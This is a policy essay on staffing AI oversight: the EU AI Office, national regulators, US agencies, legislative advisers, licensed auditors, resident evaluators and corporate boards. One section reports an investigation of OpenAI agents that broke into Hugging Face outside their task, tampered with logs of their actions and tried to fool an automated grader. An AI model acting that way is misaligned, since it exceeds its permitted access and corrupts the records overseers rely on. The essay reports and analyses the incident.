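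From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's rights before putting a system into service, and send the results to a market surveillance authority. The Commission has drafted a template for the assessment with help from the EU's fundamental rights agency, and Uuk reports that anyone can comment on it until 15 January 2027. However, a template cannot ensure that the people filling it in speak to anyone the system will affect.

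### How many specialists the AI Office has

The AI Office has grown, though more slowly than it planned. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, once counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the Act. Transformer reports that by late 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, but in mid-2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

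Far fewer people work on the most capable models. Virkkunen said that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, Stan said that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, and in October, Uuk cited about 40 for the safety unit. The figures may count slightly different groups, but by all of them the team seems small for a job that includes testing models, reading developers' safety reports and following up incidents. Voss has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people.

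The Office has difficulty hiring. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at a low rate, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The EU citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI specialists, and Transformer reports that the Office is also under political pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. At least two employees left for AISI in 2025.

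The Office has still attracted some strong people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. In late 2025 it had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the post had closed the previous December. Mätzler reports that it has since filled the post. This is progress, because an experienced adviser can help a small team decide which tests are worth running.

The Scientific Panel makes up for part of the shortage. Its members can help design tests, advise on which models to class as posing systemic risk, and evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf. But they have other jobs, and most cannot read the confidential documents the Office obtains. The Office still needs its own staff to choose the right experts, understand their advice, and keep working on cases after the experts return to their other jobs.

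### National authorities and supervised trials

National market surveillance authorities, many of which already check the safety of other products, remain responsible for most high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these authorities also supervise tests in regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a controlled programme in which a developer tests a new system with a regulator's guidance, usually before selling it. This teaches the developer what the law requires and the regulator how the system works.

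A sandbox is demanding to run because the authority needs all three kinds of expertise during the same trial. If a company is trying out a new sepsis alarm, engineers have to judge whether the test would reveal its faults. Lawyers have to work out how the AI Act applies alongside the rules on medical devices and patients' data. Someone also has to know that blood results arrive late on the night shift, because an alarm that works in a daytime trial may fail at night. The Act requires national authorities to have permanent staff who understand AI, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety, but few of them will also know how a particular hospital works.

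If a developer follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it under the Act for infringements during the trial. This protection encourages companies to take part and to be open about problems. But if the authority lacks the right specialists and gives bad guidance, the protection could let the developer of a harmful system escape a fine. The authority may also later have to investigate a product that its own staff helped to develop.

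National authorities can ask the Scientific Panel for help, but they must apply through the AI Office, which decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and considers how much time the panel's experts have. Governments can also share what they know through the AI Board. At its meeting on 18 November, member states compared their experience with sandboxes and with appointing market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Board also agreed to elect its chair for two years, which should give that person more time to learn the job.

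The 2026 amendments moved some of the work to Brussels. The new Article 75a gives the AI Office some of the powers of a national authority over systems that run on a model from the same company. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office was planning 53 more posts for central enforcement and a sandbox of its own. Small countries will benefit, since they would struggle to hire people who can test a system built on a frontier model. But the Office will be further from where people use these systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission cannot use physical coercion itself, so the Office will still need national authorities if a company refuses to cooperate.

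The amendments also gave national authorities more time to prepare by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. An authority could use that time to hire engineers and lawyers, and to find nurses or caseworkers to advise it during trials. The Scientific Panel can help it test a model, but the authority would still have to find those nurses or caseworkers itself.

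## How existing regulators and legislatures obtain specialists

Few countries have a body like the AI Office. Most leave AI to existing regulators, such as financial supervisors and data protection authorities, which hired their staff for other work. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but have some influence on how others use, buy and regulate models. Their sample includes the UK, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the EU itself. About four in five of the bodies that govern general-purpose AI in these jurisdictions have mandates that predate it. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, including AISI, have no enforcement powers.

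Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. They used AI tools to help extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

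Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, partly by which languages they could read, so the proportions do not describe the whole world. They excluded the United States, China and anything related to defence. They also recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability, so their data would not distinguish a financial regulator with forty engineers from one with none.

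A regulator that has taken on AI duties but has no AI specialists can hire some, borrow them for a year or two, share them with other regulators, or consult a committee. Many of the best-documented examples come from the United States because public auditors there report on how agencies staff this work.

### Hiring permanent staff

Permanent employees can follow a case for years and remember why earlier ones failed, but they are expensive and slow to recruit. The US government's personnel office put the average time to hire a federal employee at about 100 days in 2023. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000, far less than leading AI companies can offer. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, blames burdensome hiring procedures, uncompetitive wages and the low prestige of government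 jobs. It recommends using existing powers to raise technical salaries.

Higher salaries would not have protected many of the government's new AI specialists from the workforce cuts that the Trump administration began in February 2025. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, confirmed that the Biden administration had set up a task force on AI talent and drawn up recruitment plans. About a quarter of the government's AI job advertisements date from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Many of the new specialists were therefore still on probation when the cuts began, and agencies can dismiss probationary employees much more easily than others.

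Government Executive (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, dismissed generative AI experts who were on probation, and that three-quarters of its AI governance team left. Its separate AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025 and was later disbanded. Some employees came back, but the agency assigned many of them to fill gaps elsewhere. GAO warned that some of the agency's AI systems might have to stop for lack of staff.

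The cuts were political, and a government with different priorities could have protected the posts. Still, a regulator that hires all its specialists at once is vulnerable for a year or two because the whole team is new.

### Borrowing people for a year or two

Agencies can bring in specialists on secondment, where the person keeps a job elsewhere, or through a fellowship, a fixed-term position that an agency, a charity or a company may pay for. Both are quicker to arrange than a permanent post. A 1970 US law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations for up to two years, with a possible extension. The agency and the home employer decide between them who pays the salary.

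The Trump administration announced the Tech Force in December 2025, aiming to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise the programme and proposes adding a reserve of specialists who could help the government without interrupting their private careers.

Turnover is the main weakness. If a regulator has ten such posts, each specialist stays for two years, and replacing one takes six months, then on average only eight posts are filled, and half the people in them have been there for less than a year. An investigation followed by an appeal can easily last longer than two years. The engineer who designed a test may therefore be gone when a court asks her to explain it, which gives a developer that knows this a reason to delay.

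Borrowed specialists are better suited to tasks with a clear end, such as designing a test or training permanent staff to run it. They can also find out whether the regulator needs a full-time specialist.

### Sharing specialists between regulators

A shared pool of specialists makes sense when several regulators need the same skill only occasionally. If ten regulators each need a language-model tester for a fifth of the year, hiring separately costs ten salaries, while a pool could do the same work with two people. Those two could also check each other's results. But two people may be too few when all the regulators need them at once, for instance if a fault in one widely used model affects banks, hospitals and schools in the same week.

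The UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator became a full member the following year. A small central team coordinates joint projects, but each regulator keeps its own experts and powers. In April 2024, with about £2 million from the government, the forum began a one-year trial of an advice service for companies whose questions involved more than one regulator. A company building a chatbot for bank customers could get one answer covering both financial rules and data protection.

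Regulators can set up such a forum without a new law, but a forum created this way has no power to make its members lend specialists. Each member has its own legal duties and deadlines, which will usually come first when staff are short. The medicines regulator and the equality body are not members, although AI systems in hospitals and hiring fall largely within their fields.

Eyre (2023) and a co-author proposed a more ambitious pool, a US AI Service that would help federal agencies use AI to improve public services. They modelled it on the US Digital Service, a team of technologists established by President Obama, and suggested that the president create it by executive order. An executive order would be fast, but a later president could undo it just as fast. Pooling scarce specialists in one office saves money, but only while the office stays open. The Trump administration has since turned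 the Digital Service into the home of DOGE, its cost-cutting team, and closed 18F, another small group of government technologists.

### Committees of outside experts

Advisory committees cost less than the other arrangements because a regulator pays members only for occasional work. They can also attract people who would not take a government job, such as practicing surgeons.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, announced a Digital Health Advisory Committee in October 2023. The committee has nine core voting members and can bring in others for particular subjects. It first met in November 2024, to discuss medical devices that use generative AI, and met again a year later to discuss such devices for mental health. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, far more than a committee that meets once a year could examine.

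The committee can still help with questions that apply to many devices, such as what evidence a company should supply when a chatbot's answers vary from one conversation to the next. Permanent staff must then turn that advice into tests and apply them to each product. The staff also choose the committee's questions, so it may never discuss a problem they have overlooked. The agency does not have to follow the committee's advice.

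Adding more committees does not remove the need for specialists within agencies, because someone in each agency has to read what the committees recommend and know enough to tell which recommendations matter. By GAO's count, the US executive branch had ten oversight and advisory groups with a role in the government's use of AI by July 2025, and agencies had 94 government-wide requirements to meet.

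### One central body or many sector regulators

A government must also decide where its specialists should work. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue for a strong central body, using policing as their example. Traditional AI tools were difficult to build, they argue, but the work of building them produced much of the evidence about their safety. To build a facial recognition system, engineers had to define a correct match, collect labelled examples and count the errors. One police force could also learn from another's results because both systems did the same task.

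With a general-purpose model, a police officer can simply ask a chatbot to summarise a witness statement, without anyone having defined a good summary or measured how often the model produces one. Every sentence in the summary might be accurate, but it could still omit the one detail that would clear a suspect. Safety testing becomes optional, and a police force may lack the skills to do it. Relins and Birks want police to stop using these models in operations until there is enough evidence. They call for a national safety infrastructure with the independence and authority to produce that evidence and decide when use is acceptable.

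England and Wales have 43 local police forces, and it would be wasteful for each to hire people to test the same model. A central body could do the testing for all of them, and could also spot patterns across organisations. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and that no body is responsible for combining the reports.

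But Relins and Birks also make a point that counts against relying on the centre: a model's behaviour may be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and results from one setting transfer poorly. A national laboratory would face the same difficulty, and would need detectives to say which omissions from a witness statement could ruin a case. If the detectives marked the essential facts in 200 old statements, engineers could count how many the model's summaries left out. The count would be useful evidence about that one task, though it would not prove the model safe for all police work.

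Financial regulation offers the strongest case for leaving AI oversight to regulators who know the sector. Schwab and colleagues found five guidance documents for financial firms, none of which creates a statutory duty, but they classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. The regulator already supervises the firms, has contacts there, and can raise the matter at its next inspection. Something similar happened in Chile, where companies at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on transparency. According to an expert Schwab and colleagues interviewed, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

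Sector regulators have much less power over the developer. Of the 97 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in sector-specific documents, 25 apply to developers or other providers. Only four call for evaluation of the model itself, and none of those is enforceable. The regulators' reporting channels also keep their old triggers, so a serious AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone.

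It makes sense for a central body to test widely used models and collect incident reports, while sector regulators judge particular uses and enforce the rules. The two would need to exchange information constantly. For example, a police regulator should be able to ask the central body why a model's summaries leave out certain facts, and the central body should learn when officers find a new kind of error. The US military already divides the work roughly this way, and its experience shows how the arrangement can break down.

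### The Pentagon's seven empty posts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon oversees its own use of AI. In February 2026 officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department, and those that GAO examined included automatic target recognition. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issues guidance and provides services such as training, but the armed services and defence agencies have to apply the guidance and find the experts they need themselves.

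In 2023, the central office had authority to fill ten posts in "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three as of February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the ten posts included an ethicist, and that officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Dividing 378 uses among three people gives 126 each, and a full team would still have had about 38 each. The office could therefore never have examined every system closely, and it depended on the services having their own experts.

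According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the GAO report, the council in which the services discuss Responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials prioritized other work. Officials from four parts of the department said they had encountered problems during that time that working together would have helped solve. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets. By April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

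GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that for four of the uses, respondents said no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Respondents for three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten examples cannot represent all 378, and GAO did not show that the vacancies caused these gaps. But a working council and a fully staffed central team are the obvious places to take such questions.

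The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but its record gives some reason to doubt that it will follow through. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon decide who was responsible for finishing defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation remains open. The department's January 2026 strategy stresses speed, and the office's Responsible AI division was supposed to accelerate adoption by building trust in AI. An office responsible for both adoption and trust may find it easier to get resources for adoption.

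### How legislatures get technical advice

Legislators rarely test a system, but they have to decide which powers regulators should have and recognise when a company witness is avoiding a question. Between 1972 and 1995 the US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment to help them. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. In its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million. For each major study, it assembled a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, then published the options open to Congress without recommending one.

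Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the office the next year. They wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics said the office duplicated other bodies' work and delivered its reports too late. The complaint about speed was partly fair, since a full study often took more than a year. But closing the office removed people who could explain a technical dispute to both parties, without making the advice any faster, and left members more dependent on lobbyists, agencies and their own small staffs.

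GAO has taken over some of the work and created a larger science and technology team in 2019. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes recruiting AI specialists. GAO is well suited to checking whether an agency did what it promised, as it did with the Pentagon. Advising Congress on a technology before there is a programme to audit is a different job, and would compete with GAO's audits for the same experts.

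Germany's parliament still has such an office. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run it under contract since 1990, for about €2 million a year. A parliamentary committee chooses the subjects and receives the reports, and the institute employs the researchers. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the office published a paper explaining how such models work and what effects they might have. This was quick enough to be useful, although a background paper takes less work than a full assessment.

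The German arrangement may have lasted partly because it is cheap and the parties jointly choose what it studies. Its researchers can also draw on colleagues at the institute. But parliament has to renew the contract regularly, and a committee that must agree on subjects may avoid the most divisive ones. A small outside office also cannot help a legislator who must respond to an amendment by the next day.

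The US Congress relies for specialist help partly on fellows, who work in a member's or committee's office, usually for about a year. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, placed six AI fellows in Congress. A fellow can read a draft bill within hours and point out, for example, that its definition of AI would cover a spreadsheet. But she advises only one office, often belonging to one party, and takes most of her knowledge with her when she leaves.

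### Specialists who come from industry and go back

Those six AI fellows also drew attention because Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to pay for their programme while Congress was considering how to regulate these companies. Even a fair-minded fellow could hesitate to recommend a rule that her sponsors strongly opposed. Charitable funding raises a similar but milder concern. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also places fellows in government, relies on philanthropic funding, and critics have argued that its donors' concern about catastrophic risks influences which dangers legislators hear about.

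A future employer can influence a specialist as much as a present one. The Tech Force's partner companies agreed to consider its members for jobs afterwards. This makes the programme more attractive to young engineers, but someone who reviews a company's system while hoping to work there has a reason to be lenient. Owning shares in a former employer creates the same conflict of interest.

Chief AI officers lead a federal agency's work on its own use of AI. Agencies had to appoint these officers and publish plans for governing their AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025). A council coordinates the officers' work, and under President Trump the emphasis has moved towards faster adoption, according to Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* traced 27 former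 officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them.

That finding slightly eases the concern that large numbers of career officials leave to sell their contacts to AI companies. It does not rule out conflicts of interest, because an officer who came from a technology company and returned to one would also have continued an existing career. Chief AI officers mainly oversee the systems their agencies buy and use, so the study provides little evidence about officials who investigate developers. To find out whether the prospect of a job affected officials' decisions, researchers would need to compare how officials treated their later employers with how they treated other companies.

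Defenders of these exchanges reply that few other people have the skill. The figures Reuel and colleagues cite on where new AI PhD graduates work support this claim. Someone who has run a developer's safety tests also knows which records exist and which excuses are implausible. A regulator that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would avoid some conflicts of interest, but it might have to accept companies' explanations because nobody on its staff could challenge them.

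Regulators have good reason to hire specialists with ties to industry, but not to let them work on every case. A regulator can require new staff to sell their shares, keep them away from decisions about a recent employer, and publish who pays for each fellow. It can also pair a specialist from industry with a permanent official who has no plans to leave. US law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave, though they can take a job with a company immediately. A longer ban would give more protection but put off more applicants, especially if they were unpaid in the meantime.

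The ten-post team with two-year terms would also lose about four people each year, many of whom would look for work with the companies they had been examining. If people stayed for ten years, the team would lose about one each year. Higher salaries and secure posts therefore reduce conflicts of interest as well as vacancies, and a government comparing the cost of permanent staff with that of fellows should count this as a benefit of permanent staff.

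## Outside auditors, evaluators inside companies, and boards

A government that can't hire enough specialists can make companies hire some instead. New York City did this when it required employers to have independent auditors test their hiring tools. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, without a law requiring them to.

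The promise is part of a White House accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. According to 杨, the companies also have until the end of January to write standards for their internal safety controls and set up independent committees to review their compliance with the accord. Nobody has yet fully defined which "key areas" the controls should monitor. The first auditors may therefore arrive a month before they have a standard to audit against, and a company that dislikes their findings could end the contract. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups had urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent.

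### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to go easy on the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this incentive with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

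The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. Repeating a chimney reading is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. But the result gives a government good reason not to let developers pick their own auditors.

Two industry proposals deal with this differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them only if the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, so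 a developer could not keep those findings to itself.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed that companies fund a shared standards body with a board of independent technical experts, according to Claims Journal (2026). He compared it to Finra, an industry-funded body that supervises American brokerage firms under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. His proposal is closer to Gujarat's central pool, because no company would choose its own examiner. The companies could still jointly lobby for easier tests, so the government would have to supervise the body properly.

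### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act would rely on licences to keep auditors honest. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Each developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and retain at least one private auditor, called an independent verification organisation. CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules.

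A developer could still choose the most accommodating auditor on the list, so the threat to revoke an auditor's licence would have to be credible. CAISI would need staff with the same kind of expertise as the auditors, who could tell when an audit had missed something. The draft would let CAISI charge fees and pay critical technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows.

One of the auditors' two jobs would be to check whether the developer follows its own plan. For example, if the plan promises to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons, and the auditor finds that the developer skipped a test, the auditor could refer the violation to the federal attorney general or to a state attorney general who had chosen to receive such referrals. The developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

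The other job is to judge whether the plan is good enough. A developer that ran every test it had promised would have kept to its plan even if the tests were too easy. The auditor could then only report the weakness to CAISI and recommend better tests, which, as Transformer points out, the developer would not have to adopt. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could write rules setting minimum standards. Those rules might eventually make some recommendations mandatory.

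The advice could reasonably be left optional, because a private firm doesn't answer to voters and may be wrong, and a developer would need a way to appeal if the firm could give it orders. A compromise would be to require a written reply, so that a developer that refused the advice would at least leave its reasons on record for the next investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, can't make anyone follow its recommendations either, but the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

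The draft would give auditors "sufficient access to company materials", but a developer might consider a folder of test reports sufficient, while the auditor might want the unreleased model, its raw logs and access to the people who ran the tests. Auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity also gives auditors one less reason to be careful, which makes the licence even more important.

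Trahan's office argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. They can probably hire faster, though they would be competing with developers for the same people. The risks they would assess are hacking, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. A team would need security testers, biologists, chemists, and someone with the legal skill to judge whether a vaguely worded plan had been broken. Assessing these risks would not require anyone who has used an AI system in a hospital or been refused a benefit by one.

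Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte later introduced the audit section as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private auditors, but it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

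### What outsiders could establish at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it became clearer how much access is "sufficient". OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms unusually openly. The researchers took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services. They had seven agreed questions, one added by OpenAI, and planned to spend two days on the premises.

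The researchers needed more than the initial two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To check how complete the new set was, the researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. The extra time also let them correct mistakes. For example, until the third visit they had thought a word in the messages was the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent.

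This access let them answer questions that a summary from OpenAI could not have settled. The agents' reasoning showed that their main motive was to learn how the test was scored, and that they knew the attack was outside their task. Some had also tampered with the records of their actions. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not people. Someone who saw only the agents' actions could easily have guessed a different motive.

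The agreement did not cover other important questions, so the team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, or whether the planned fixes would work. The team could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. It also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems directly.

Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves. Reading about 1,300 transcripts in six days would have meant about 72 per person per day, and most were extremely long. So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was responsible for a small part of the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

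OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some drafting and editing decisions, though the researchers stand by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, which is strong evidence that even an unpaid investigator can have something to lose.

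A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter thought legislators should consider requiring them to for sufficiently serious incidents. Unlike more courtesy on either side, a legal requirement would remove investigators' fear of not being invited back.

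### The dismissals at OpenAI

The METR investigation needed more than documents, so the team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. Outside evaluators need such conversations, but the rules for them can be uncertain, as a dispute two months later showed.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In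 a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the investigation found. A developer may reasonably keep some secrets, even from an evaluator it trusts. But the dismissals could harm outside evaluation regardless, because employees who are unsure what they may discuss will probably discuss less, and an evaluator may never learn what they left out.

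The Great American AI Act would protect employees who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay if a company retaliates. An ordinary conversation about how a dataset was built might not count as such a report. An audit contract could fill that gap by naming the staff the auditor may question and stating what they may disclose.

### Government evaluators inside companies

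Wijk and colleagues reached OpenAI 16 days after the end of the period they were investigating. Evaluators who already worked there might have noticed something sooner. The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

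As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a company may rely on a model for months before the public sees it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require limits on how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

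The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require plants to give inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid plants from warning staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can watch a shift change, sit in on a meeting about a faulty pump, and compare what they saw with the plant's records. An inspector who visits once a year has to rely much more on those records.

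Even so, inspectors can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years, and the NRC inspectors based at the plant had not caught it.

An evaluator can learn less by walking around an AI company than an inspector can by walking around a nuclear site. An evaluator who has a desk at the company but no permission to read the logs might learn little more than a visitor. The equivalent of the nuclear inspector's free movement would be a computer account that lets the evaluator open test results and training records without asking first.

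Large American banks also have government examiners on their premises, and these examiners can come to defer to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews with staff, described a culture too deferential to banks. One employee said that within three weeks on the job they had seen examiners being captured, meaning that the examiners had started to share the bank's point of view. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a single set of trades while dozens of examiners worked on site. Senate investigators found that the bank had disclosed repeated breaches of its risk limits in its reports, but that examiners had failed to follow them up.

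Beim's evidence is a set of impressions, and the JPMorgan examiners may have been overwhelmed rather than friendly. Data from factory inspections support the worry more directly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and also when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit.

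The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The NRC generally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant, and bank regulators generally move the lead examiners of the largest banks after five. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they examined. Rotation loses knowledge, since a new inspector has to learn which pumps tend to fail. The loss would probably be smaller at an AI company, where much of what an evaluator knows about a model is out of date within a year, so Congress could set a shorter limit. Regulators can also occasionally send a second team to repeat some of the resident team's checks, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

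Placing three evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 18 people, more than half of the roughly 30 who worked at the centre earlier in 2026. Rotating them every two years would mean finding nine replacements a year.

### Whether a board needs an AI expert

A company's board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which no auditor can do. Few directors know much about AI. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, advise caution about appointing one who does. They note that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the qualifications to be a good director of a public company. Those who do have often spent years in the technology industry, and may own shares in AI companies or do business with the company's suppliers.

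Their most interesting objection is that an expert could make the rest of the board worse. Other directors might defer to her, ask management fewer hard questions, and feel less need to learn about AI themselves. If she then misjudged a risk, nobody else would be able to notice.

Gesser and colleagues suggest that every director should have a basic understanding of AI, and that boards can get the rest from managers and outside advisers. They have some interest in this answer, since law firms are among the advisers they recommend. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. This protection limits the directors' liability but doesn't improve the advice. Managers who want to release a model may also be biased when they advise the board on whether to release it.

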